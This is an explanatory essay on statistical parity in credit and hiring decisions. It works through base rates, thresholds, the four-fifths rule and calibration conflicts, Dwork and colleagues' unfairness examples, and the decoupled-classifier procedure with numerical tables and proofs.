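# Statistical parity and separate classifiers for each group: does Dwork and colleagues' argument apply to deployed credit and hiring systems?

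## Statistical parity, base rates and thresholds

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires a system that chooses among people to select the same share of every group. Under parity, a bank that approves half of the men who apply for a loan must also approve half of the women who apply. Parity is one of the easiest tests in algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly, because an auditor can check it by counting decisions.

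Parity is harder to think about when the groups differ in the outcome the decision maker cares about. Suppose one group repays its loans more often than another. A lender could still approve the same share of each group, or it could give up on equal shares and fit a separate rule to each, judging each applicant by the patterns in her own group. An employer predicting who will succeed in a job faces the same choice. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) described cases in which parity holds and the outcome is still plainly unfair. In 2018, Cynthia Dwork and other co-authors published a procedure for training a separate classifier for each group.

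### Scores, thresholds and labels

In this example, 200 people apply for loans, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. A statistical model gives each applicant a score, which is its estimate of the chance that the person will repay. The example uses only three scores to keep the arithmetic short.

| Score | Applicants in A | Of these, repay | Applicants in B | Of these, repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
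| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 50 | 15 |
| All | 100 | 69 | 100 | 51 |

The "repay" columns count labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome, which is 69% in A and 51% in B. A threshold turns scores into decisions. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, it approves 80 people in A and 50 in B, so the selection rates are 80% and 50%. The score and threshold together make a classifier, a rule that takes what the lender knows about a person and returns yes or no.

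The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the standard result that if a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong rejection, the best rule approves everyone whose chance of repaying exceeds one half. For lenders, the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. If a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns, a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is six in seven, about 0.86, so the lender in the table should approve nobody below 0.9. Selection rates then fall to 50% in A and 20% in B.

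The textbook chapter uses credit data that the US Federal Reserve published. The label in that data records whether a person fell 90 days behind on any account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection account, during a set period. This is a reasonable stand-in for default, but it differs from failure to repay a particular loan, and a model's accuracy measures only how well it predicts the label.

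### The formula and its looser forms

Write D = 1 for an approval and G for the applicant's group. Statistical parity is the equation

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

Real selection rates almost never match exactly, so people use approximate versions of parity. One limits the difference between the two groups' rates to some small amount, which is how Dwork and colleagues define parity for a yes-or-no decision. Another sets a minimum for the selection-rate ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher.

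The two versions can give conflicting results. In the table, the difference is 30 percentage points at thresholds of both 0.6 and 0.9, but the ratio drops from 0.625 to 0.4. The conflict is greatest when selection is rare. An employer who hires 2% of one group and 1% of another has a difference of only one percentage point but a ratio of 0.5.

The ratio matters in practice because of US employment law, which distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice, for instance one test score required of everybody, disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. As a first screen for disparate impact, federal agencies use the four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), set out in guidelines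 on employee selection. Under that rule a procedure generally looks suspect if

$$\frac{\text{lowest group's selection rate}}{\text{highest group's selection rate}} < 0.8$$

Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than the threshold can still count against an employer if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on only a few applicants.

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, complain that computer scientists have turned a rule of thumb into a definition. In an actual case, an unequal selection rate is only the start of the inquiry. The plaintiff has to connect it to a particular practice, and the employer can defend that practice as a business necessity. Courts also put more weight on tests of statistical significance than on the ratio of selection rates. Watkins and Chen found no official justification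 for the figure of 0.8, only a recollection that the drafters of an early version compromised between a camp that wanted 70% and one that wanted 90%. The EEOC has proposed rescinding the guidelines that contain the rule. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact (Daily Report, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, 2026).

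### Why people want parity

The parity formula contains no label, so an auditor needs only the decisions and the applicants' groups. This is an advantage when nobody trusts the recorded outcomes. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a system that a medical school at St George's Hospital built to screen applicants, based on records of earlier human screening. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Non-native speakers made more of those mistakes, and the system came to associate race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance. It kept doing so after non-native applicants' English had improved. Checking the system's accuracy against the old decisions would probably have revealed little, because those decisions were the problem. Comparing selection rates by group would have shown a gap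 but could not have explained it.

The medical school's system also used proxies, which are inputs that partly or fully reveal group membership. Deleting group membership from the data does little about them. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history. Visits to a particular website may be only slightly more common among women, but a history contains many such weak signals, and together they identify a person's sex rather well. A model that would have used the deleted attribute can infer it from the remaining data and end up as essentially the same classifier.

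Parity applies to the decisions, so it can be assessed without knowing which inputs the model used. If selection rates are equal, no combination of postcode and shopping habits has lowered one group's overall chance of approval relative to the other's. Dwork and colleagues reject parity as a general definition of fairness, but they accept this point and add that under parity a person's outcome reveals nothing about which group the person belongs to.

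Some people hold the more direct view that every group has an equal claim to whatever is on offer, so fairness consists of equal shares. Parity is also often the easiest fairness condition to handle mathematically, which *Classification* gives as one reason it is popular with machine learning researchers.

### The conflict with calibration

Two alternatives to parity both rely on the label. Equal error rates require the lender to approve the same share of eventual repayers in each group, and the same share of eventual defaulters. Calibration within groups requires people with the same score to have the same chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. The model in the table is calibrated. For example, in each group, 18 of the 30 people who score 0.6 repay. But its error rates are unequal, because at a threshold of 0.6 the lender approves 91% of the repayers in A and 71% of those in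 B.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) showed that parity, which they define as equal average scores across groups, cannot hold alongside calibration when base rates differ. If the score is calibrated, 18 of the 30 people who score 0.6 repay, and their scores also add up to 18. The same is true at every other score, so a group's average score must equal its base rate. The base rates are 0.69 in A and 0.51 in B, so no calibrated model can give the two groups equal average scores.

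Their definition concerns scores, but a lender mostly cares about approvals. The lender can keep its calibrated model and still approve exactly half of each group by setting the threshold at 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. The approved applicants then repay at different rates, 90% in A (45 of 50) and 72% in B (36 of 50). Among the people it turns away, 48% in A and 30% in B would have repaid.

No choice of thresholds can remove both of those gaps while keeping the selection rates equal. For any group,

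$$\text{base rate} = s \times r_1 + (1-s) \times r_0$$

where *s* is the selection rate, *r*₁ the share of approved people who repay and *r*₀ the share of rejected people who would have. If all three quantities on the right were the same in A and B, the base rates would have to be the same as well. *Classification* proves the general version, for scores and decisions alike.

A lender that faces unequal base rates and wants parity usually has to either alter the scores, so that a 0.6 no longer means the same chance of repayment in each group, or set different thresholds for the groups. Occasionally, the same share of each group scores above a common threshold, and the lender needs to do neither. Different thresholds expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment because they openly use group membership, but a single threshold that approves 80% of one group and 50% of another exposes it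 to a claim of disparate impact.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue against statistical parity often conflate three claims: that parity is not sufficient for fairness, that it reduces accuracy, and that separate classifiers do better than a single one. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

*Classification* describes a company that hires the same share of two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen employees do worse on average, and their group acquires a bad track record through no fault of its own. This is a good objection to treating equal selection rates as sufficient for fairness, but not to requiring them along with other conditions, because the company could choose carefully in both groups and keep the rates equal.

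The loss from requiring parity depends on the population and on how much mistakes cost. With a single threshold of 0.6, the lender in the table makes the right decision for 148 of its 200 applicants. The most accurate way to reach parity with this score is to set thresholds of 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B, which gives 142 right decisions, a modest loss. Now suppose a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. A single threshold of 0.9 produces 63 repaid loans and 7 defaults, for a profit of 63 − 42 = 21. The most profitable way to reach parity is to approve 20 people in each group. The lender then refuses 30 applicants in A who each have a 90% chance of repaying, and its profit falls to 12. Neither change gives anyone in group B an additional loan.

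Real credit data support the same conclusion. *Classification* reports an analysis by Hardt, Price and Srebro that compared several ways of setting thresholds, using Federal Reserve figures on about 174,000 people. A single threshold earned more than thresholds that equalized error rates, and those earned more than thresholds that equalized selection rates. With equal selection rates, the false positive rate, here the share of bad risks that the lender approves, was more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group. The size of the loss from equalizing selection rates is much less certain than its direction. The analysts had only aggregate statistics, so they could move thresholds but could not retrain the score for parity, and the chapter warns that this may overstate the loss. The ratio of six to one was also an assumption. If the labels are wrong in the way the medical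 school's were, a loss of measured accuracy may not be a real loss.

On the data used for fitting, the best separate classifiers cannot do worse than the best shared one, because a lender free to choose a rule for each group can choose the same rule twice. Whether they do noticeably better depends on what the shared model has missed. In the table, separate thresholds add nothing to accuracy, because a score of 0.6 means the same chance in both groups, so the best cut-off is the same. A separately trained model would help only if it sorted the members of a group better than the shared score does, for example because job tenure predicts repayment in A but not in B.

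A shared model sometimes misses little that separate models would catch. The textbook chapter describes a standard model trained to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, although calibration by group was not a requirement in training. According to the chapter, this is to be expected when a model can detect group membership, from the attribute itself or from proxies, and calibration should generally fail when it cannot. The case for separate classifiers should therefore be strongest where the shared model is too simple, or has too little information, to tell the groups apart.

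Separate rules for each group can still satisfy statistical parity. Thresholds of 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B select exactly half of each group.

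## What Dwork and colleagues' examples show

A lender with equal selection rates can still choose which members of each group to approve. *Fairness Through Awareness* gives three short examples in which this choice leads to outcomes that Dwork and colleagues call "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view.

### Students steered to different subjects

In one example, the most talented students in a protected group, S, go into science and engineering, and the less talented go into finance. In the rest of the population, the reverse is true. An organization that wants talented people but knows nothing about S recruits finance students from both groups. It gets the less talented students from S and the most talented students from the rest of the population.

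Suppose each group has 100 students, 50 of them talented, and four in five students follow their group's custom.

| | Finance: talented | Finance: less talented | Engineering: talented | Engineering: less talented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

An employer who hires every finance student takes 50 people from each group, so parity holds exactly. Of the 50 hired from the majority, 40 are talented, compared with 10 of the 50 hired from S. If the employer learns about the customs in S, it can hire engineers from S and finance students from the majority. It still takes 50 people from each group, so the selection rates don't change, but now 40 of the 50 from each group are talented.

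Dwork and colleagues explain that "the errors come from *ignoring* membership in S". An employer who deleted group membership from its files, hoping to be fair, could make the same mistake.

The ignorant employer in the example of the steered students would gain nothing by abandoning parity, because it would still recruit from finance. Dwork and colleagues titled the example "Reduced Utility", which could suggest that parity causes the loss. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) attributes reduced utility to parity, on the grounds that parity is an additional constraint and so "necessarily compromises utility". That explanation does not fit this example, and "necessarily" is also too strong. A constraint does not reduce utility when the best available rule already satisfies it, as the informed employer's rule does.

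### Unqualified people chosen on purpose

In the next example, a decision maker selects unqualified members of group S in order to cite their poor results later as a reason to stop selecting from S.

A lender with the 200 applicants in groups A and B could do this by approving the 50 people in A who score 0.9 and the 50 in B who score 0.3. Half of each group gets a loan. The lender's records then show repayment rates of 90% in A and 30% in B, although the groups' base rates are 69% and 51%. The records omit the 36 people in B who had higher scores and would have repaid.

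The company that hired carelessly from one group built the same bad record by accident, so malice is not essential. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes an extreme case, a lottery that draws a number from one to ten for each woman and accepts her unless the number is nine or ten. This gives parity with any rule that accepts 80% of men, however careful that rule is. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that bad choices in one group can arise naturally when a model has little or no training data about that group.

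Dwork and colleagues also cite a report by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky about job interviews. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms apparently comply but take less care to invite the best ones. Makhlouf and colleagues note that a decision maker can game several fairness criteria in this way, parity especially easily. If a lender approves 50% of each group, an auditor who only counts approvals can't tell whether it chose applicants well, badly or at random.

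The alternative in *Fairness Through Awareness* compares individuals. Somebody, perhaps a regulator, specifies a distance *d* between any two people for the task at hand, close to 0 for people who are alike and close to 1 for people who are very different. If *p* is a person's chance of approval, a fair classifier must satisfy

$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

for every pair of people *x* and *y*. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, are equally likely to repay and the distance between them is near zero. The lender cannot then approve the applicant from A with certainty and leave the applicant from B to a lottery. The condition can also deal with the steered students, but only if whoever sets the distances knows that an engineer from S resembles a finance student from the majority.

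This distance is the "awareness" in the title, and Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying access to it is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They still use parity in the same paper, in a method called "fair affirmative action" that imposes parity while treating similar people as similarly as possible.

Hardt and colleagues credit Dwork and colleagues with the further objection that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the outcome is correlated with group membership. This objection applies only when base rates differ between groups, which none of the three examples assumes.

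### A targeted subset

Parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subsets. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who shows an ad to the members of a group S most likely to want the product, and to an equal share of outsiders who almost certainly do not want it. Clicking on the ad may then be strong evidence that a person belongs to S, even though seeing it is not. Suppose S and the rest of the population are equally large, and the advertiser shows the ad to 100 people in each. If 30 members of S and one outsider click, 30 of the 31 people who click belong to S.

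*This Thing Called Fairness* describes a case with the targeting reversed. The system shows the ad to white users who want the product or qualify for it, and to minority users who do not want it or cannot afford it. Both groups see the ad at the same rate, but only the white users can benefit.

*Fairness Through Awareness* also describes an advertiser who wants no customers with AIDS. Suppose that parity is required between HIV-positive and HIV-negative people, and that one in ten HIV-positive people has AIDS. The advertiser puts everyone with AIDS and one in ten HIV-negative people into one category, and refuses to do business with anyone in it. The refusal rate is 10% in both groups, so parity holds even though the advertiser has excluded everyone with AIDS.

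Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) illustrate the general problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, half of a population is black and half is white, half of each race is male, and a classifier accepts only black men and white women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

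Audits by race and by sex both find parity, yet black women and white men are always rejected. Kearns and colleagues found similar, though not necessarily as extreme, violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness algorithms often satisfy their constraints for single attributes but leave substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

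Subset targeting is an objection to checking parity only for broad groups, and Kearns and colleagues propose requiring it for narrower ones as well. They require it across a large but structured collection of groups, such as the combinations of protected attributes, of which ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024. They cannot require it for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Even in a structured collection, finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning heuristics can work in practice.

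### A feature that reverses its meaning

*Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) contains a mathematical counterpart to the example of the steered students. In the majority group, everyone with a positive value of a feature *x* succeeds and everyone with a negative value fails, while in the minority group the opposite is true.

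A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and approves the person if the total reaches zero. With group membership *g* as an input, it approves when

$$wx + vg + b \ge 0$$

Without *g*, the most accurate linear rule approves everyone with a positive *x*, which is right for the entire majority and wrong for the entire minority. Adding *g* lets the rule set a different threshold for each group through the term *vg* + *b*, but *w* still has the same sign for both groups. If *w* is positive, the rule favors people with a high *x* in both groups, and in the minority those are the people who fail. The rule can then do no better on the minority than approving everyone or no one, which is right half the time. A negative *w* creates the same problem for the majority.

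Therefore, no linear rule can exceed 50% accuracy in both groups. This limit depends on half of each group succeeding, since approving everyone in a group where 70% succeed would be right 70% of the time. The example also shows that group-specific thresholds cannot correct a shared score that ranks one group's members in the wrong order.

Milder reversals are plausible in practice. *How big data is unfair*, on downes.ca, gives the example of a social network that tries to identify fake user names. Among white Americans, an unusual name is a typical sign of a fake profile, but in some ethnic groups names are far more diverse and a genuine name may be unique.

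Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues looked for a related effect in photographs by training linear classifiers to recognize people in suits. Only 44 of their 506 suit pictures showed women. One of the ten women whom the shared classifier ranked highest wore a tuxedo, which was more typical of the men in the data, and adding gender as an input did not change the ten. Training separate classifiers for men and women replaced two of them. Overall accuracy was 94.5% with both approaches. The researchers call the experiment anecdotal. It shows how a shared classifier might rank women higher if they resemble the men in its data, but it cannot establish how often this happens.

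### The cost of coupling

A coupled classifier is one rule from a limited family that serves every group, whether or not it takes group membership as an input. Decoupled classifiers give each group its own rule from the same family. To compare the two, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues define the cost of coupling. Let *C* be a family of classifiers, *D* a population with *K* groups, and *L* the average loss, which for yes-or-no decisions can be the share of people the rule gets wrong. Then

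$$\text{cost of coupling} = \max_D\left[\min_{c\in C}L_D(c)-\min_{c_1,\ldots,c_K\in C}L_D(c_1,\ldots,c_K)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the loss of the best shared rule minus the loss of the best separate rules. The maximum is the largest value of this difference across populations.

If separate rules lower the overall loss, at least one group does better under its own rule. The overall loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so if it falls by 0.25, at least one group's loss must fall by 0.25 or more. Whatever shared rule the lender chooses for that population, another rule from the same family would make far fewer mistakes about the members of some group.

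For linear classifiers, the cost of coupling is at least 1/4. The full version of the paper, *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017), proves this using only four types of people in equal numbers. The feature *x* and the group *g* are each 0 or 1, and a person succeeds exactly when the two differ. The last column of the table gives the condition a linear rule must meet to classify each type correctly.

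| Group *g* | Feature *x* | Succeeds? | Condition for a right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | *b* < 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | *w* + *b* ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | *v* + *b* ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 1 | No | *w* + *v* + *b* < 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w* + *v* + 2*b* ≥ 0, while adding the top and bottom ones gives *w* + *v* + 2*b* < 0. These contradict each other, so every shared linear rule is wrong about at least one of the four types, each a quarter of the population. Separate linear rules make no mistakes, because they can approve people with *x* = 1 in group 0 and people with *x* = 0 in group 1. The gap is therefore at least 1/4. Adding features unrelated to the outcome does not close it, because for any fixed values of those features only *b* changes, and the same contradiction holds for every *b*.

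Computer scientists call this pattern of outcomes the parity function, or exclusive or. The name is unrelated to statistical parity. In the proof, half of each group succeeds, so perfect separate classifiers select half of each group and satisfy statistical parity even though nobody required it.

The best shared rules do not satisfy parity. One of them approves everyone except people in group 0 with *x* = 0. Its only mistake is approving people in group 1 with *x* = 1, so it selects all of group 1 but only half of group 0. Any other shared rule that is wrong about just one type also violates parity, because its mistake pushes one group's selection rate to 0% or 100% while the other's stays at 50%. The only shared linear rules that satisfy parity approve everybody, approve nobody, or approve the same value of *x* in both groups, and each of these is wrong about half the population.

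| Rule | Right in group 0 | Right in group 1 | Selected in group 0 | Selected in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A best shared linear rule | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| A best shared linear rule with parity | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate linear rules | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Requiring parity lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points if the lender uses a single linear rule, but doesn't lower it at all if the lender uses two, one for each group. The proof is a good reason to avoid relying on a single limited classifier, but not a reason to reject parity.

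It also does not estimate what a real lender loses by using a shared rule. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, point out that the cost of coupling is a worst case over all populations. Separate classifiers can also perform less well than expected when data are limited. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025), they did not beat a pooled model on a dataset with imbalanced groups.

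### Two reasons for using one rule

A lender may use one rule because its model is too simple to treat the groups differently. A more flexible model solves this problem. A decision tree, which sorts people with a sequence of questions, can start with group membership and then use different questions for each group. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues describe trees of unlimited size as "already decoupled". A linear model can do the same if the lender adds interaction terms, which multiply group membership by each of the other inputs and so give every group its own weights.

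The bound of 1/4 also holds for decision trees of limited size, but for larger trees the proof requires more unusual populations. For a tree with 1,024 final branches, it uses an outcome that depends on eleven yes-or-no inputs (ten features and the group) and flips whenever any one of them changes. Such a tree can test all eleven inputs for at most half the population, and its predictions for everyone else are no better than chance. Loan repayment is unlikely to work like this. The theorem is therefore a more serious warning about simple scorecards than about large, flexible models that can use group membership.

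A lender may instead use one rule because the law or its own policy forbids it to use group membership. A more flexible model may not help in that case. Without *g*, the lender cannot distinguish the two types of people with *x* = 1 in the proof, although one succeeds and the other fails. If it approves both with probability *p*, its error rate is 1 − *p* for the people who succeed and *p* for those who fail. The same is true at *x* = 0, so the lender is wrong half the time overall, regardless of the size of its model or the amount of data it has.

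Wang and colleagues prove a general version for groups whose inputs have the same distribution. They measure a rule's error as the distance between its predictions and people's true chances of success. For any group-blind rule, the average error in the group it predicts less accurately is at least half the average difference between the two groups' chances of success at the same inputs. That difference is 1 in the reversed-feature example, so the error is at least one half.

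A richer group-blind model can help when the permitted inputs reveal the group. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the first group's values of *x* cluster around −*m* and the second group's around *m*. People in the first group succeed if *x* is above −*m*, and people in the second if *x* is below *m*. A group-blind rule with a single cut-off misclassifies at least half of one group. A rule that approves everyone between −*m* and *m* becomes almost perfect as the clusters move apart, because *x* then shows which group a person belongs to. This rule uses *x* as a proxy for group membership, which may be what the ban on using group membership was meant to prevent.

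### Legal limits and the choice of groups

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues restrict their argument to cases where using group membership is legal and ethical, and they say a full account of the pros and cons is "beyond our expertise". They warn that some jurisdictions forbid employers from using different methods for different protected groups, or even from giving the same attribute different weights for different groups. They add that separate classifiers could be used to discriminate if the objective that combines them is badly chosen.

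Dwork and colleagues also say that treating group membership as a known yes-or-no input is an oversimplification. A person's membership may be obscured, the definition of a group may be ambiguous, and it is unclear which combinations of groups should have their own classifier or how far to subdivide.

To illustrate the last difficulty, suppose the four-type population is changed so that the meaning of *x* flips with race and flips again with sex. If the lender trains one linear classifier for men and another for women, the original problem recurs within each sex, with race in place of *g*, and each classifier is wrong about at least a quarter of the people it classifies. Four classifiers, one for each combination of race and sex, would remove the error, but the lender would first have to know that both attributes matter.

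## How the decoupling procedure picks a classifier for each group

Once a lender has settled which groups to use, the procedure that Dwork and colleagues published in 2018 has it train many classifiers for each group, then choose one per group using a single objective that covers everybody. If the lender instead kept whichever classifier made the fewest mistakes on each group's records, it would have no control over how the groups' selection rates or error rates compare.

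### From candidates to a combination

The basic version, Algorithm 1, has three steps.

1. Split the training data by group.
2. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on each group's data to get a set of candidate classifiers, no two of which select the same number of people.
3. Try every combination of one candidate per group, and return the combination with the lowest joint loss. A joint loss is an objective that can depend on each group's errors and on how many people are selected from each group.

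For a group of 100 people, there is at most one candidate classifier for each number of approvals from 0 to 100, so there are at most 101. Two such groups give up to 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations.

Group-specific thresholds arise in the second step. Learning algorithms usually produce a score, and Dwork and colleagues note that in practice the candidate classifiers come from applying different thresholds to it. If a learner returns only its most accurate classifier, the lender can get others by retraining it with more weight on repayers or on defaulters. In both cases the lender can pair any candidate classifier for one group with any for the other, so it can change one group's threshold without changing the other's.

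If the law required the same score threshold for both groups, the lender would add applicants one at a time from a combined ranking as it lowered the threshold. It would have at most 201 combinations to choose from instead of 10,201. Decoupling lets a lender rank each group separately and set a separate threshold for each, and an argument that relies on the full procedure assumes that the lender is allowed to do both.

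The search grows quickly with the number of groups. Five groups of 100 people each have about ten billion combinations. The lender can save time by recording each candidate classifier's selections and errors once, so that each combination needs only a little arithmetic. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit that uses this kind of shortcut to search for one threshold per group on a shared score. On a standard census dataset, the search took 0.04 seconds with two racial groups, 0.79 seconds with four and 42.9 seconds with five.

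### Joint losses, including parity

Write $s_k$ for the selection rate in group *k*, $e_k$ for the share of the group that the classifier gets wrong, $n_k$ for the size of the group and $n$ for the total number of people. The simplest joint loss is plain error, the share of all decisions that are wrong:

$$L_{\text{error}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, e_k$$

Strict statistical parity uses the same quantity but rules out unequal selection rates:

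$$L_{\text{strict}} = \begin{cases} L_{\text{error}} & \text{if } s_1 = s_2 = \ldots = s_K \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so any combination with equal selection rates beats every combination without them, unless it is wrong about everybody. A weighted version lets the lender trade errors against the gap:

$$L_{\lambda} = \lambda\, L_{\text{error}} + (1-\lambda)\sum_k \left| s_k - \bar{s} \right|$$

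Here $\bar{s}$ is the plain average of the groups' selection rates. Only errors count when λ is 1, and only the gap counts when λ is 0.

Statistical parity is one of the goals that decoupling can serve. Dwork and colleagues also write joint losses for selecting equal numbers from each group, whatever the groups' sizes, and for selecting a preset number from each group. With preset numbers, the lender can skip the search and train one classifier per group. Another objective is to select an exact total number of people, which would suit an employer with ten vacancies.

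### A search over nine pairs

In this example, two new groups each have 100 loan applicants. In group 1, 60 would repay, and in group 2, 30 would. Each group has only three candidate classifiers, to keep the search short.

| Group | Approved | Errors | Approved but would default | Rejected but would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 50 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 60 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
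| 2 | 30 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 40 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| 2 | 50 | 26 | 23 | 3 |

The lender adds up the errors for each of the nine pairs.

| | Approve 30 in group 2 | Approve 40 in group 2 | Approve 50 in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 40 in group 1 | 38 | 42 | 50 |
| Approve 50 in group 1 | 32 | 36 | 44 |
| Approve 60 in group 1 | 30 | 34 | 42 |

If the lender minimizes only the number of errors, it chooses the pair of classifiers that approves 60 people in group 1 and 30 in group 2, with 30 errors. Only two pairs satisfy strict parity. One approves 40 people in each group with 42 errors, and the other approves 50 in each with 44, so the lender chooses the first.

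Parity adds 12 errors in this example. The difference in base rates is enough to make some errors unavoidable when selection rates must match. Most of the increase is in group 1, where the lender now rejects 14 more people who would have repaid and 6 more who would have defaulted. In group 2, it approves 3 more people who will repay and 7 more who will default.

The weighted objective gives the lender intermediate options.

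| Weight on errors, λ | Best pair | Gap in selection rates | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.91 | 60 and 30 | 30 points | 30 |
| 0.83 to 0.91 | 50 and 30 | 20 points | 32 |
| 0.77 to 0.83 | 50 and 40 | 10 points | 36 |
| Below 0.77 | 40 and 40 | None | 42 |

Closing the first ten points of the gap adds 2 errors, closing the next ten adds 4, and closing the last ten adds 6. The pair of 50 and 40 has a selection-rate ratio of exactly 0.8, so it passes the four-fifths rule with half the additional errors of strict parity. A lender whose aim is to pass that rule would make more errors than necessary if it wrote strict parity into its objective.

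### Why the most accurate candidates are enough

For each number of approvals, step two keeps only the most accurate classifier. At a fixed number of approvals, that classifier has both the fewest bad approvals and the fewest lost customers, so it is the best choice even for a lender that cares much more about defaults than about lost customers.

To see why, write π for a group's base rate, FP for the share of the group that the lender wrongly approves, and FN for the share that it wrongly rejects. Every error is one or the other, so $e = FP + FN$. Everyone the lender approves is either a wrong approval or a repayer whom it did not reject, so $s = FP + (\pi - FN)$. Adding and subtracting these equations gives

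$$FP = \frac{e + s - \pi}{2}, \qquad FN = \frac{e + \pi - s}{2}$$

The group's base rate doesn't depend on the classifier, and *s* is fixed, so wrong approvals and wrong rejections rise and fall together with *e*. In group 1, the candidate that approves 50 people makes 18 errors, of which 4 are wrong approvals and 14 are wrong rejections. Any other classifier that approves 50 people in that group and makes 20 errors must make 5 wrong approvals and 15 wrong rejections.

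Dwork and colleagues call a joint loss monotonic if it never falls when a group's error rate rises and all the selection rates stay the same. This means that if the lender has approved a repayer and rejected a defaulter from the same group, swapping those two decisions must not lower the loss. Plain error and both versions of parity meet this condition.

According to Theorem 2 in the full version of their paper, Algorithm 1 finds the lowest possible joint loss on the training data if the loss is monotonic and the learner is optimal. An optimal learner finds the most accurate classifier in the family for each achievable number of selections.

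To prove this, suppose the best possible combination approves 40 people in each group. For each group, the learner has produced a classifier that approves 40 people and makes no more errors than that group's classifier in the best combination. Substituting the learner's classifiers does not change the selection rates and cannot increase the errors, so by monotonicity it cannot increase the loss. The search in step three includes the substituted pair, so its result is at least as good as the best combination.

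Real learners may not be optimal in this sense. If a lender fits one linear score and varies only the approval threshold, every candidate classifier gives income and job tenure the same relative weight, although the best rule for approving 10 people might weigh them differently from the best rule for approving 50. The procedure runs with any learner, but the guarantee does not apply if the learner isn't optimal. The theorem also covers only the people in the training data, and Dwork and colleagues prove separate bounds for new applicants.

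Monotonicity has to be a weak condition to admit parity. A stronger condition might require that correcting any single mistake never makes the objective worse. Strict parity fails that test because, at 40 and 40, approving one more repayer in group 1 would break the equality and raise the loss to 1. Dwork and colleagues rejected a condition of this kind because it would exclude parity.

Theorem 2 also bears on the earlier example of the lender that met parity by approving the 50 lowest scorers in group B. That lender made 71 wrong decisions in the group, but would have made only 29 by approving the 50 highest scorers. An optimal learner discards the bad classifier at step two because a better one approves the same number of people. A lender that runs the procedure honestly, on trustworthy labels, can therefore have parity without the careless selection that made parity look bad in that example.

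### Equal errors and levelling down

Some objectives that sound fair are not monotonic. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants few errors in both groups and also wants the two error rates to be close:

$$(1-w)(e_1 + e_2) + w\,|e_1 - e_2|$$

The weight *w* applies to the gap, so a higher *w* gives equality more priority. Suppose the error rate rises by one percentage point in the group with fewer errors. The first term rises by 1 − *w* points and the second falls by *w* points. If *w* is above one half, the objective improves even though neither group is better off.

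In the nine-pair example, approving 60 people in group 1 and 30 in group 2 gives error rates of 16% and 14%. With *w* = 0.6, the objective is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.132. Now suppose another classifier for group 2 also approves 30 people but makes 16 errors. Both error rates are then 16%, and the objective falls to 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.128, even though the lender turns away one more repayer and approves one more defaulter in group 2, with no benefit to group 1.

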